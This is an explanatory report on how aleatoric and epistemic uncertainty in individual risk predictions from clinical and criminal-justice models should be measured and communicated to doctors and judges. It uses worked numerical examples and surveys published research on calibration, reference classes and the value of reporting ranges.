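# Telling doctors and judges how uncertain a model's prediction is

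## Two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction about one person

A risk prediction model estimates the probability that a particular person will have a particular outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or an arrest before trial. Statisticians fit the model to the records of people whose outcomes they already know. The items it uses from each record, such as age, blood pressure or number of earlier convictions, are its predictors, and the probability it gives for a new person is that person's risk estimate. The doctors, judges and prison officials who read these estimates usually have to make a decision about the person soon afterwards. Many models give a single figure. Researchers in medicine, law and machine learning disagree about whether the reader should also learn how much to trust it, and their disagreement starts from a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty.

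Anna and Ben are two patients leaving hospital. A model estimates that each has a 60% risk of returning within a year. Its developers could have built it slightly differently, using another sample of old records or another form of equation. If they ended up with three versions that used the same predictors and did equally well across all patients, those versions might give 58%, 60% and 62% for Anna, but 20%, 70% and 90% for Ben. Both sets average 60%, and the ward doctor sees only that figure.

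Nearly all the uncertainty in Anna's prediction is about the outcome. Whichever version is right, about six in ten patients with her record come back, but we can't tell from any version whether she will. This is *aleatoric uncertainty* (from *alea*, Latin for a die), the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if we knew the true probability given the recorded predictors. Ben's prediction has plenty of it too, but we are also unsure which probability applies to him. This uncertainty about the probability itself is *epistemic uncertainty*. It arises because data are few, the model may be wrong or the case is unfamiliar.

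*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), compares two cases in which a person might put the odds at even. Nobody can say how a tossed coin will land. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would settle the question. The survey also shows how a single probability hides this difference. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will give heads a probability of one half, and so will someone who knows nothing about the coin and thinks every possible bias equally likely, because the second person's answer is an average over those biases and doesn't show how uncertain they are about the coin. Ben's 60% is an average of that sort.

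### Putting numbers on the two parts

There are two standard ways to split a person's total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The more common one uses entropy, which measures how hard an outcome is to predict. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. The decomposition, as Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, is

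total (entropy of the average risk) = aleatoric (average entropy of the versions) + epistemic (mutual information).

The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which of the three versions was correct. The mutual information is the average amount by which knowing this would reduce the uncertainty.

For Ben, the entropies at 20%, 70% and 90% are 0.722, 0.881 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.691. The entropy of his average risk, 60%, is 0.971 bits. The difference, 0.280 bits, is his epistemic uncertainty. Anna's average risk is also 60%, so her total uncertainty is also 0.971 bits. But the entropies of her three versions average 0.970, so her epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.001 bits.

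The other decomposition uses variance. If the outcome is coded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, its variance is p(1 − p), so the total for a 60% risk is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the versions. For Ben, that is the average of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.09, or 0.153. The epistemic part is the variance of the three risks. They lie 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 from their mean, and the average of the squared distances is 0.087. The two parts add up to 0.24, as the law of total variance requires.

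| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, entropy (bits) | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.001 |
| Ben, entropy (bits) | 0.971 | 0.691 | 0.280 |
| Anna, variance | 0.2400 | 0.2397 | 0.0003 |
| Ben, variance | 0.240 | 0.153 | 0.087 |

A practical advantage of variance is that the square root of its epistemic part is in the same units as the risk. That square root is 29 percentage points for Ben and less than 2 for Anna.

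The two methods give different proportions, with 29% of Ben's uncertainty epistemic by entropy and 36% by variance. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, explain that each measure follows from a way of penalising a bad forecast. A logarithmic penalty leads to entropy, and a squared-error penalty leads to variance. On their account, a measure of uncertainty follows from choices already made about the model and the penalty, so there is no further fact about which percentage is the real one. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, compare the two and choose variance, because critics have shown that the entropy version breaks some rules that a measure of ignorance should obey. Both methods also take the set of versions as given. If Ben's three versions had shared a mistake,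 they might have given 58%, 60% and 62% for him too, and the epistemic part would have been close to zero.

### What more data can remove

Textbooks often describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. This is roughly right, but each claim holds only under a certain condition.

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the list of predictors stays fixed. Suppose that 100 past patients had exactly Anna's record and 60 of them came back. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70% (the usual 95% interval). With 10,000 such patients, the range would narrow to about 59% to 61%, but whether Anna will come back would be just as uncertain. A new predictor can reduce that uncertainty. Suppose a new blood test divides the 100 patients into two equal groups, and 90% of one group came back and 30% of the other. Once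 Anna has taken the test, her risk is either 90% or 30%, and the average entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.675 bits.

But each half has only 50 patients, so the 30% is less certain, with an interval of roughly 17% to 43%. More generally, Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that adding a predictor tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. They conclude that the two kinds depend on the setting and that changing the setting can turn one into the other.

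The new predictor may simply be a better measurement. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) uses breast cancer diagnosis as its running example. An unreliable clinical test adds aleatoric uncertainty, and switching to a more reliable test removes some of it. The paper traces epistemic uncertainty to the patients in the data. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so the training records may include few young women, which leaves the model with little evidence for a prediction about one. In criminal justice, a brain scan could play the role of the new test. A brain-imaging study by Aharoni and colleagues (2013) followed released offenders for four years and found a 52% chance of rearrest among those with low activity in one brain region during a task, against 31% among those with high activity. Without the scan, a parole board would be using a figure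 somewhere between the two.

Only data of the right kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example. All the training records come from one group, in which the outcome is a coin flip. In another group, the outcome depends entirely on a hidden yes-or-no fact that the first group's records carry no information about. A prediction for someone in the second group has one full bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden fact would have none. A million more records from the training group would not reduce this uncertainty, but one record from the second group would remove it. If Ben is a kind of patient that his hospital has hardly ever admitted, more records of its usual patients may do very little to reduce the epistemic uncertainty in the prediction about him.

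In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) divide epistemic uncertainty into three types. *Estimation uncertainty* comes from having only one sample of patients. *Model uncertainty* comes from the developer's choices, such as the type of equation. *Applicability uncertainty* comes from differences in how hospitals measure things and whom they treat. The team trained models to predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied every model to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When the team also varied the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the patients, the average span with 10,000 training patients was 39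 points, although the models were on average about as good as before at separating malignant tumours from benign ones. The team studied only one disease and generated the larger training samples artificially from real patients' records, so the exact widths may not apply elsewhere. But the gap between 4 and 39 points is large enough that, for other diseases too, varying only the training sample probably misses much of the uncertainty.

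### The reference class problem

Anna's risk before her blood test could be given as 60%, the rate among patients with her record at the time, or as 90%, the rate among patients with that record and a bad test result. Both figures are correct, and both are about her. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*: one person belongs to many groups with different risks, and the data alone do not determine which group to use.

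Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces this difficulty to the logician John Venn, who pointed out in 1866 that any individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The statistician Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, works through the case of a man named Sam who wants to know his risk of dying in the next twelve months. An insurer can count deaths among men of Sam's age who smoke and drink as he does, but the result changes if the men must also match his diet or exercise. Each added detail also shrinks the group, until only Sam is left and there is no useful death rate to calculate. Dawid finds little empirical evidence that the estimated risk settles down before that point.

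Stern shows how much this can matter in patient care by reviewing a study by Lemeshow and colleagues (1995), which applied two models that predict death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. Across the whole group, the models were about equally accurate, and their average predictions differed by one percentage point. But their predictions for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%. APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, but they share only three (coma, creatinine and blood oxygen).

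Stern also gives a toy example in which three of six patients will die. A method might sort them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. Its predicted death rates, 67% and 33%, would be correct for both groups. There are nine ways to form such groups, all equally accurate, and no patient is in the same group in all nine.

Only some of these gaps are epistemic uncertainty. The three versions in Ben's case use the same predictors, so at most one of 20%, 70% and 90% can be the true rate among people with his record, and better evidence could in principle show which. APACHE II and MPM II use different predictors, so if one gave a patient 30% and the other 55%, both could be exactly right about the groups they describe. Data from more patients would not remove that difference. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty also has to mention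 the recorded predictors, because a person has no single "true probability" until the list of predictors is fixed.

Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that a different understanding of probability would not avoid the problem. People usually raise it against those who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek finds versions of it in the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts too. Hu, in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), applies the argument to debates about fairness. Hu argues that even if people with the same risk score have the outcome at the same rate in two groups, this cannot determine what the score means for a person, because real people belong to many groups at once. Defenders of risk scores sometimes say that such equal rates make the score mean the same thing for members of both groups.

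The most constructive reply is to accept the point and ask what risk figures are for. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a simplified description of the case plus a rule that turns the description into a number. His medical example is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They had presumably described her as a woman with a certain gene mutation and looked up the rate. Other doctors might have described her differently. Höltgen considers the figure useful because, over many cases, such figures add up to about the right number of cancers. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper in philosophy of science, reaches the compatible result that making predictions for many people at once eases the problem, but statistics alone still cannot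 solve it for one of them. This helps a health service plan its budget, but Anna's doctor has to advise a single patient.

### Who reads the figures

Five tools come up repeatedly in this report. In medicine, QRISK3 estimates the chance that a person in the United Kingdom will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners read the estimate, often together with the patient, and under English guidance they should offer a statin if it is 10% or higher. The CRASH calculator, developed from a trial in about 10,000 people with head injuries, estimates the chance of death within 14 days and of death or severe disability at six months. Emergency doctors and neurosurgeons can consult it when considering treatment and talking to the family.

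In criminal justice, the commercial product COMPAS ranks a defendant or offender from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of reoffending. Judges and probation officers in parts of the United States see the score when deciding on bail, sentence or supervision. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to give one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest, with a separate flag for violence. American judges see these results when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. RisCanvi, which the prison service of Catalonia has used since 2009, sorts prisoners into risk bands for outcomes such as violent reoffending. Prison staff and supervising judges use it when deciding on leave and parole.

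The two tools for doctors give a percentage, but the three justice tools mostly give a rank or a band, so a judge may never see the 60%, let alone a range around it. One exception is COVR, a program that estimates the risk of violence and can inform hearings on compulsory psychiatric treatment. Dawid describes a typical COVR report as giving a chance of between 20% and 32% over the next several months, with a best estimate of 26%.

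### What to tell the person who decides

People disagree about what a doctor or judge should learn about Anna and Ben beyond their shared prediction of 60%. There are four main answers.

One view is that the 60% is enough, provided that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the people to whom it gives 60% have the outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often defend this view by arguing that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant if a decision must be made immediately. Suppose that a visit from a nurse would prevent a return to hospital in half of the patients who would otherwise come back. The visit then has a 30% chance of preventing a return for Anna and the same chance for Ben, because the calculation uses only the 60% and not the spread of Ben's three figures.

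Others want the uncertainty shown. Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe AI for health and beyond* that human experts in healthcare and criminal justice need to see levels of uncertainty to decide how to use a model's output. Bhatt and colleagues argue that people who treat all predictions alike will rely too much on the poor ones and too little on the good ones. The case for showing uncertainty is stronger when the expert can do something other than act at once. A doctor who sees 20%, 70% and 90% might order another test for Ben but not for Anna.

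Other researchers would have the model pass uncertain cases to a human. *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* (Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer, 2022) proposes this for decisions about job seekers. When the predicted probability falls in a middle zone, the system assigns no category and an experienced caseworker takes over. Who gets referred depends on which kind of uncertainty triggers the referral. A middle zone from 30% to 70% would refer both Anna and Ben, who are each at 60%, while a rule based on the spread between versions would refer only Ben.

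The last answer is that the professional needs something other than numbers. A doctor may want to know which of Ben's circumstances the model leaves out, and a judge may want reasons that a defendant can contest. A second percentage doesn't provide either of these. Barreñada and colleagues want the uncertainty acknowledged, but they come close to this view when they write about personalised medicine. They expect the personal part of care to come from the conversation between clinician and patient, because every risk estimate describes a group.

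## The view that a calibrated probability is enough

Some argue that a calibrated probability, such as 60%, is enough for a ward doctor because it already accounts for every doubt relevant to the decision. Whether they are right depends on how the model arrives at the probability and on what the doctor can do next.

### From score to probability

Many classifiers first compute a number that can take any value, called a *logit*, and then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the logit z is a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant. The *sigmoid* function turns it into a risk:

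p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives 50%, 0.405 gives 60% and 3 gives 95%. A neural network that chooses between several diagnoses computes one logit for each, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three skin conditions become 67%, 24% and 9%.

Researchers often use the largest of these probabilities as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. If it is close to 100%, the outcome depends little on chance. Kaiser and colleagues note that uncertainty is greatest when all the classes are equally likely, which for three conditions means 33% each. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability is a complete description because the average of such an outcome fixes its whole distribution, as Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*. With more classes, the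 largest probability doesn't show how the remainder is divided among the others. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have an entropy of 1 bit, while 50%, 25% and 25% have 1.5 bits, although the largest probability is the same.

This reading treats the score as the true probability. A doctor who accepts it will attribute all 0.971 bits of Ben's uncertainty to chance, although 0.280 bits come from disagreement between the three versions. The reading is safe only if scores match real frequencies and the patient resembles those in the training data, and the formulas guarantee neither. Softmax only rescales a network's outputs, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that rescaling does not make the outputs match reality.

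A model can predict a risk near 100% for a patient unlike any it has seen. Suppose a logistic regression predicts death in hospital from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. All the training patients had levels between 1 and 3 milligrams per decilitre, and the fitted logit is 1.5 times the level, minus 3. The risk is then 18% at a level of 1 and 82% at a level of 3. A patient on long-term dialysis arrives with a level of 8. The logit is 9, the risk is 99.99%, and the entropy is about 0.002 bits, so the prediction looks almost certain. But the training records contain no evidence about such levels, and people on dialysis can live with them for years. The equation only extends the trend fitted between 1 and 3. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that the largest probability from a common type of neural network also approaches 100% far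 enough from the training data, in almost any direction.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

Nobody can check a predicted risk of 60% against one patient, because that patient either has the outcome or doesn't. *Risk Predictions*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, gives this as the reason for measuring calibration in groups. An analyst groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's prediction with the share who had the outcome. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

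| Predicted risk | Patients | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 12% | 2 points |
| 40% | 300 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 200 | 65% | 15 points |

Plotting the observed rates against the predictions gives a *calibration curve*, which is a diagonal line for a perfectly calibrated model. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of patients. Here it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points. Hullman and colleagues explain that, if the stakes are limited, this error sets an upper limit on how much a person can lose by taking the predictions at face value, though the real loss may be far smaller. A model with a low error isn't necessarily useful, since one that gives every patient the average risk can have an error of zero.

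The curve has its own margin of error. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give an example from a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among women with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual rate in the new data was probably between 25% and 45%, so the prediction may well have been too low.

Developers can often repair poor calibration after training, using data from patients they held back. *Platt scaling* fits a new logistic regression with the old score as its only predictor. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same number. Dividing the three skin logits by 1.5 changes 67%, 24% and 9% to 56%, 29% and 15%, so the model becomes less confident but ranks the conditions in the same order. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never falls. Chen and colleagues suggest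 it for scarce data, though the usual advice is the opposite, because such a flexible curve can fit chance patterns in a small sample. All three methods normally keep patients in the same order of risk, so a flag for the top tenth will be right just as often after the repair. If the held-back patients include nobody on dialysis, none of the three can correct the 99.99%.

The worry that neural networks are overconfident dates largely from 2017, when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the deep networks of the time gave probabilities well above their real accuracy, while a small network from the 1990s had been well calibrated. They also found that temperature scaling removed most of the problem. In 2021, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared image classifiers of several generations in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural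 Networks* and found that the newest designs were among the best calibrated. Overconfidence is therefore something to test for in each model.

In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) trained five types of model on 23,034 Americans who had had heart attacks, to predict death within 30 days. The models were logistic regression, a penalised form of it, a neural network and two methods built from decision trees. They tested the models on 17,796 patients from other countries. The calibration slopes ran from 0.96 to 1.04, with the neural network close to 1, the value at which predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. All five models slightly underestimated the average risk.

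### What calibration leaves open about one person

The five models also ranked patients about equally well. In 82% or 83% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, each model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. The models performed similarly on the usual tests, but they often gave the same patient substantially different risks.

This is possible because calibration concerns averages. A model that gives 60% to everyone with Anna's record is calibrated for them, even if the blood test would put each of them at either 90% or 30%. Similarly, the three versions in Ben's case could all be calibrated across the hospital's patients, although at most one is right about people with his record.

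A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires predictions to match frequencies in many overlapping groups at once, such as women, people over 80 and women over 80. This rules out some errors that cancel out in the overall average. But smaller groups need more data, and Hullman and colleagues consider the amount impractical for many common problems, such as choosing among a moderately large number of diagnoses. Even for small groups, the guarantee applies to the group as a whole, so calibration cannot show that 60% is the right probability for Ben.

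### Why a forced choice depends only on the average

Decision analysts can accept all this and still say that the 60% is enough. Suppose that the hospital runs a follow-up programme for patients who have gone home. Enrolling someone who would otherwise come back does 1 unit of good, and enrolling someone who would have stayed well wastes 1 unit of staff time. At a risk of p, the expected benefit of enrolling is

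p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1,

compared with zero for doing nothing. The benefit is positive when p is above 50%, which makes 50% the decision threshold.

Suppose also that each patient's three versions are equally plausible. For Anna, the risks of 58%, 60% and 62% give benefits of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24, which average 0.20. For Ben, 20%, 70% and 90% give −0.60, 0.40 and 0.80, which also average 0.20. Expected benefit is linear in p, so the average benefit over several risks equals the benefit at the average risk, which is 60% for both patients. The doctor should therefore enrol both and expect the same benefit for each.

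The calculation already includes the one-in-three chance that Ben's true risk is only 20% and that enrolling him is a poor bet, though he may still seem the bigger gamble because of it. Ben will either come back or not, and the doctor's best estimate of the chance that he does is 60%, the same as for Anna. A doctor who especially fears a missed return can give it more weight, which lowers the threshold for enrolling either patient.

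Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, states the general principle that someone who is uncertain about a probability and must act without further information should, to be consistent, use the mean of its possible values. He says it is wrong to use the median, as some had recommended. At a threshold of 65%, a doctor using the median would enrol Ben, whose median is 70%, but a doctor using the mean would not. Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008), in *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, use the principle to criticise official guidance that risk analysts should display such uncertainty. They argue that describing uncertainty about a probability is often worth nothing to the person deciding, and is never worth doing when final action must be taken on the information available now.

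One way to resist this conclusion is to reject averaging. A doctor who judges each option by its worst case would enrol Anna, whose lowest benefit is 0.16, and leave out Ben, whose lowest is −0.60. For this doctor the spread matters even when the choice is forced. Hullman and colleagues note that such caution suits some settings and not others. If the three versions are equally plausible, the doctor gives up an expected 0.20 units by leaving Ben out. The worst-case rule is more attractive when nobody can say how plausible each version is, because the average then depends on made-up weights.

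Another, more practical argument from medicine is that showing the uncertainty makes a risk harder to explain to a patient. Riley and colleagues, who favour showing it in many settings, cite Kattan's *Doc, what are my chances?* (2011) and Gerds and Kattan's book *Medical Risk Prediction Models* (2021) for this view. A doctor might explain a 30% risk of death by saying that, of 100 people like the patient, 30 will die within five years and 70 will not. The patient already has to live with not knowing which group they will be in, and adding a range around the 30% may often be an unnecessary complication. This is a good reason for a doctor to leave some numbers out of a consultation, but it doesn't show that the doctor shouldn't see them.

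### When more information is available

The decision analyst's argument covers one choice about one person. Howard's paper also shows why the spread matters once there are more people. Suppose two patients with Ben's record go home on the same day. The chance that both return is 4% if their shared risk is 20%, 49% if it is 70%, and 81% if it is 90%, so the average is 45%. For two patients with Anna's record, the chance that both return is 36%. A manager who has to keep beds free would want to know the difference. The spread also affects how much one patient's return changes the estimate for the other. If one of the two patients with Ben's record returns, the other's risk rises from 60% to 74%, while for Anna's pair it hardly moves. Howard's own example is nuclear power, where the failure of one plant can sharply raise the probability that engineers should give to the failure of a similar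 one.

It can also be worth gathering more information before acting. Suppose the doctor could find out which of Ben's three versions is right, perhaps by asking a hospital that treats many patients like him. If the answer were 20%, the doctor would not enrol him, and the benefit would be 0 instead of −0.60. If it were 70% or 90%, the doctor would enrol him as before. The average benefit would rise from 0.20 to (0 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.40. The difference, 0.20 units, is the *value of information*, and the enquiry is worth making if its drawbacks amount to less than that. The same enquiry about Anna is worth nothing, because the doctor would enrol her whether the answer was 58%, 60% or 62%.

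Anna may need a different kind of information. Suppose the blood test described earlier would put her at either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The doctor would enrol her only at 90%, so the average benefit would be (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40, and the test is also worth 0.20 units. A wide epistemic spread is therefore not the only sign that a doctor should investigate further. It shows that better evidence about the existing predictors might help, but a patient like Anna needs a new predictor.

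Neither value can exceed 0.40 units, the value of knowing the outcome in advance. A doctor who knew which patients would return would enrol only those patients, for an average benefit of 0.60, so knowing the outcome is worth 0.40 units for either patient. Howard proves that this knowledge is always worth at least as much as knowing the true probability.

How much this weakens the case for reporting only the 60% depends on whether the decision-maker can find out more first. A judge who must rule on bail this afternoon may have no way to do so, and then the argument for reporting only the average still holds. But if a judge can postpone sentencing until a fuller report arrives, the average alone isn't enough to decide whether the wait is worthwhile.

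### When the expert has evidence of their own

Defenders of the view also assume, usually without saying so, that the person using the prediction has no relevant information beyond what went into the model. Hullman and colleagues, who identify this assumption, agree that a calibrated probability is enough for such a person. They would expect the best results from following the model outright in that case, and they cite many studies in which statistical predictions beat human ones on average. But courts and hospitals often keep a human in charge because that person may notice something missing from the record, such as a patient's attitude or a defendant's remorse. The model's 60% is then calibrated for people with the same record, but may be wrong for those who also share the same attitude. In the extreme case, the expert's own observation would reveal the outcome and the model's predictors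 would be worthless, so an expert who deferred to the model would discard all the useful information.

The expert therefore has to combine two sources, and the right weights can depend on how much evidence lies behind the model's figure. Thomassen and colleagues express this as an *effective sample size*, the number of similar patients whose outcomes would fix the risk as precisely as the model does:

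effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk.

Anna's figure works out at 0.24 / 0.000267, or 900 patients. Ben's is 0.24 / 0.0867, or about 3.

Now suppose that the doctor remembers ten earlier patients with the same record as a new one, of whom only two came back. If the model's 60% rests on 10 effective cases, it counts as 6 returns out of 10. Adding the doctor's 2 out of 10 gives 8 out of 20, or 40%, which is below the threshold. If it rests on 1,000 cases, the total is 602 out of 1,010, and the risk is still about 60%. The doctor should enrol the patient in the second case and not in the first, but both look the same on a screen that shows only 60%. (The sum assumes that the doctor's ten patients are a fair sample, and memory tends to favour striking cases.)

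Evidence about the patient's own circumstances can work differently. Suppose that Ben's daughter has just moved in to look after him, and that such help is three times as common among patients who stay well as among those who return. The odds of his returning fall from 60 to 40 to 20 to 40, so his risk becomes 33%. If the same thing happened to Anna, her risk would also become 33%. The doctor doesn't need the spread between versions for this calculation, provided she knows how much more common such help is in one group than in the other. The effective sample size matters when the expert's evidence is about how often such patients return. A judge who has watched many similar defendants has evidence of this kind.

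Effective sample sizes vary widely even within one model. In Thomassen and colleagues' logistic regression for heart attack patients, they ranged from 12 to 63,125, with a median of 2,532. The largest exceed the 23,034 people in the training data and belong to patients with extremely low predicted risks. The measure assumes the model is correct, so it leaves out the disagreement between the five types of model. An effective sample size of 2,532 may therefore still overstate how certain the prediction is.

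### When averaging changes the figure itself

The argument for using the mean also depends on the doctor having it. Most tools report the result of a single fitted equation, which may differ from the average over all the equations that the data would support. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. When they refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and averaged his risks, the result was 4.7%, so he would not. The change is small and reverses a decision only for people close to their threshold, most often when the distribution of plausible risks is skewed.

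For Ben the change could be much larger. His 60% is an average over three versions of the model, but a hospital would normally build only one. The doctor would see 20% and leave him out of the programme if the hospital had built the first version, but would see 90% and enrol him without hesitation if it had built the third. The decision analyst's calculation requires the 60%, and to get that, somebody has to work out how far the plausible models disagree, even if the doctor never sees the range.

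## The view that experts should also see how sure the model is of its probability

Many medical researchers want doctors to see the range of a model's estimates as well as the average. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, illustrate why with two patients from a public set of heart disease records. They drew 1,000 random samples from the records, fitted a logistic regression to each and applied the models to both patients. The estimated risk of heart disease was 55% for the first patient and 65% for the second, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first and 15.3 for the second. The first estimate is therefore about as precise as one based on 43 similar patients, and the second about as precise as one based on 10.

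A doctor who saw only the two percentages would think the second patient was the clearer case for treatment. Kompa and colleagues would collect more information about that patient before deciding. They compare a bare estimate to a hurricane forecast that gives only the most likely point of landfall. Officials planning an evacuation also need to know where else the storm might go. On a ward that uses a model to detect sepsis, doctors could first see the patients it rates as critically ill with little uncertainty. They could then look more closely at patients whose predictions are uncertain, perhaps ordering more blood tests.

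Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, object that developers usually judge medical models by their accuracy across a whole population, which can be high even when a model serves some patients badly. Women having a heart attack, for example, tend to have different symptoms from men. A patient who asks "Are you sure?" wants to know about one prediction, and average accuracy doesn't show how certain that prediction is. The paper also calls for reporting the reason for the uncertainty, because the remedy may depend on it.

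For diagnosis, Banerji and colleagues recommend conformal prediction. For a patient with a headache, the method lists every plausible diagnosis, based on how the model's scores related to the known diagnoses of earlier patients. If the hospital chooses a level of 95% and new patients resemble the earlier ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the right diagnosis. A long list is a sign that the doctor should investigate further. Developers can adjust the method so that a dangerous cause stays on the list even when it is unlikely.

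However, the 95% is an average over patients. Kompa and colleagues explain that no general method can guarantee it for each patient, and they compare this to the difference between the average survival rate for a cancer and a rate worked out for one person. The lists could be right for 97% of common patients and 70% of patients like Ben and still meet the target. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't provide the individual measure that its advocates want. Several of the same researchers acknowledged this two years later. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical frameworks for such measures as "currently incomplete".

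Bhatt and colleagues make a similar demand on grounds of transparency. Most work on making models transparent tries to explain their predictions, often by listing the predictors that mattered most. A doctor might learn from such an explanation that Ben's 60% came mainly from his age and his earlier admissions. The explanation could be accurate without revealing that the model's training data included hardly any patients like him. Bhatt's team therefore treats uncertainty as a second form of transparency, useful to doctors, patients and boards that review doctors' decisions. They require the uncertainty estimates themselves to be calibrated, because otherwise the estimates would give readers false information.

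Abroshan and colleagues say in passing that courts should also see how sure a model is of its probability, but their worked examples are breast cancer and degenerative brain disease. The case for courts needs its own argument, because a judge ruling on bail often can't wait for more information. However, courts hear from two sides, so a defence lawyer could use a wide uncertainty range to argue that a high score deserves little weight, and nobody in a consulting room has quite that role.

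### Five reasons for reporting a range

Riley and colleagues make the fullest case, using CRASH, a calculator for head injuries, as their main example. For an invented 54-year-old, CRASH gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. A doctor can safely treat the risk as high because every value in that interval is high. If the interval had run from 8.1% to 89.1%, the same 59% estimate might have been too imprecise to guide any decision about this patient. CRASH displays its interval, but IMPACT, another calculator for the same kind of injury, gives only the single figure.

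The most basic of their five reasons is that a single figure doesn't show how much the estimate depends on which patients were in the training data. To demonstrate this, they simulated patients whose true risks were known, trained models on samples of 50 to 5,000 patients, and compared the predictions for the same nine people. With the smaller samples, the estimates for one person could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. Doctors already expect a clinical trial to give a confidence interval for a drug's effect, and Riley's team wants prediction models to meet the same expectation.

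Two more reasons are that hospitals and guideline bodies have to decide whether to adopt a model, and that journal reviewers and regulators have to judge the research behind it. Riley and colleagues used the same method to develop two models for predicting death after a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. For one patient, the model built on 500 gave a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Anyone who saw that interval would hesitate to use the model for such a patient. Poor models are common. A review of 606 models for predicting the course of Covid-19 judged 545 to be at high risk of bias.

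These are good reasons for developers to calculate and publish intervals, but weaker reasons to show them on the ward doctor's screen, because a guideline committee can read a technical report and reject a bad model before any doctor sees it. The case for showing doctors the interval depends more on the individual decision, especially on whether the interval includes the decision threshold.

### The share on each side of the threshold

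Riley and colleagues suggest reporting how much of a person's uncertainty distribution is on each side of the threshold. Suppose doctors treat people whose risk is at least 5%, and 60% of one patient's distribution is below 5% and 40% is above. The doctor might then look for more information before deciding. In the follow-up programme with a 50% threshold, one of Ben's three versions is below the threshold and none of Anna's are.

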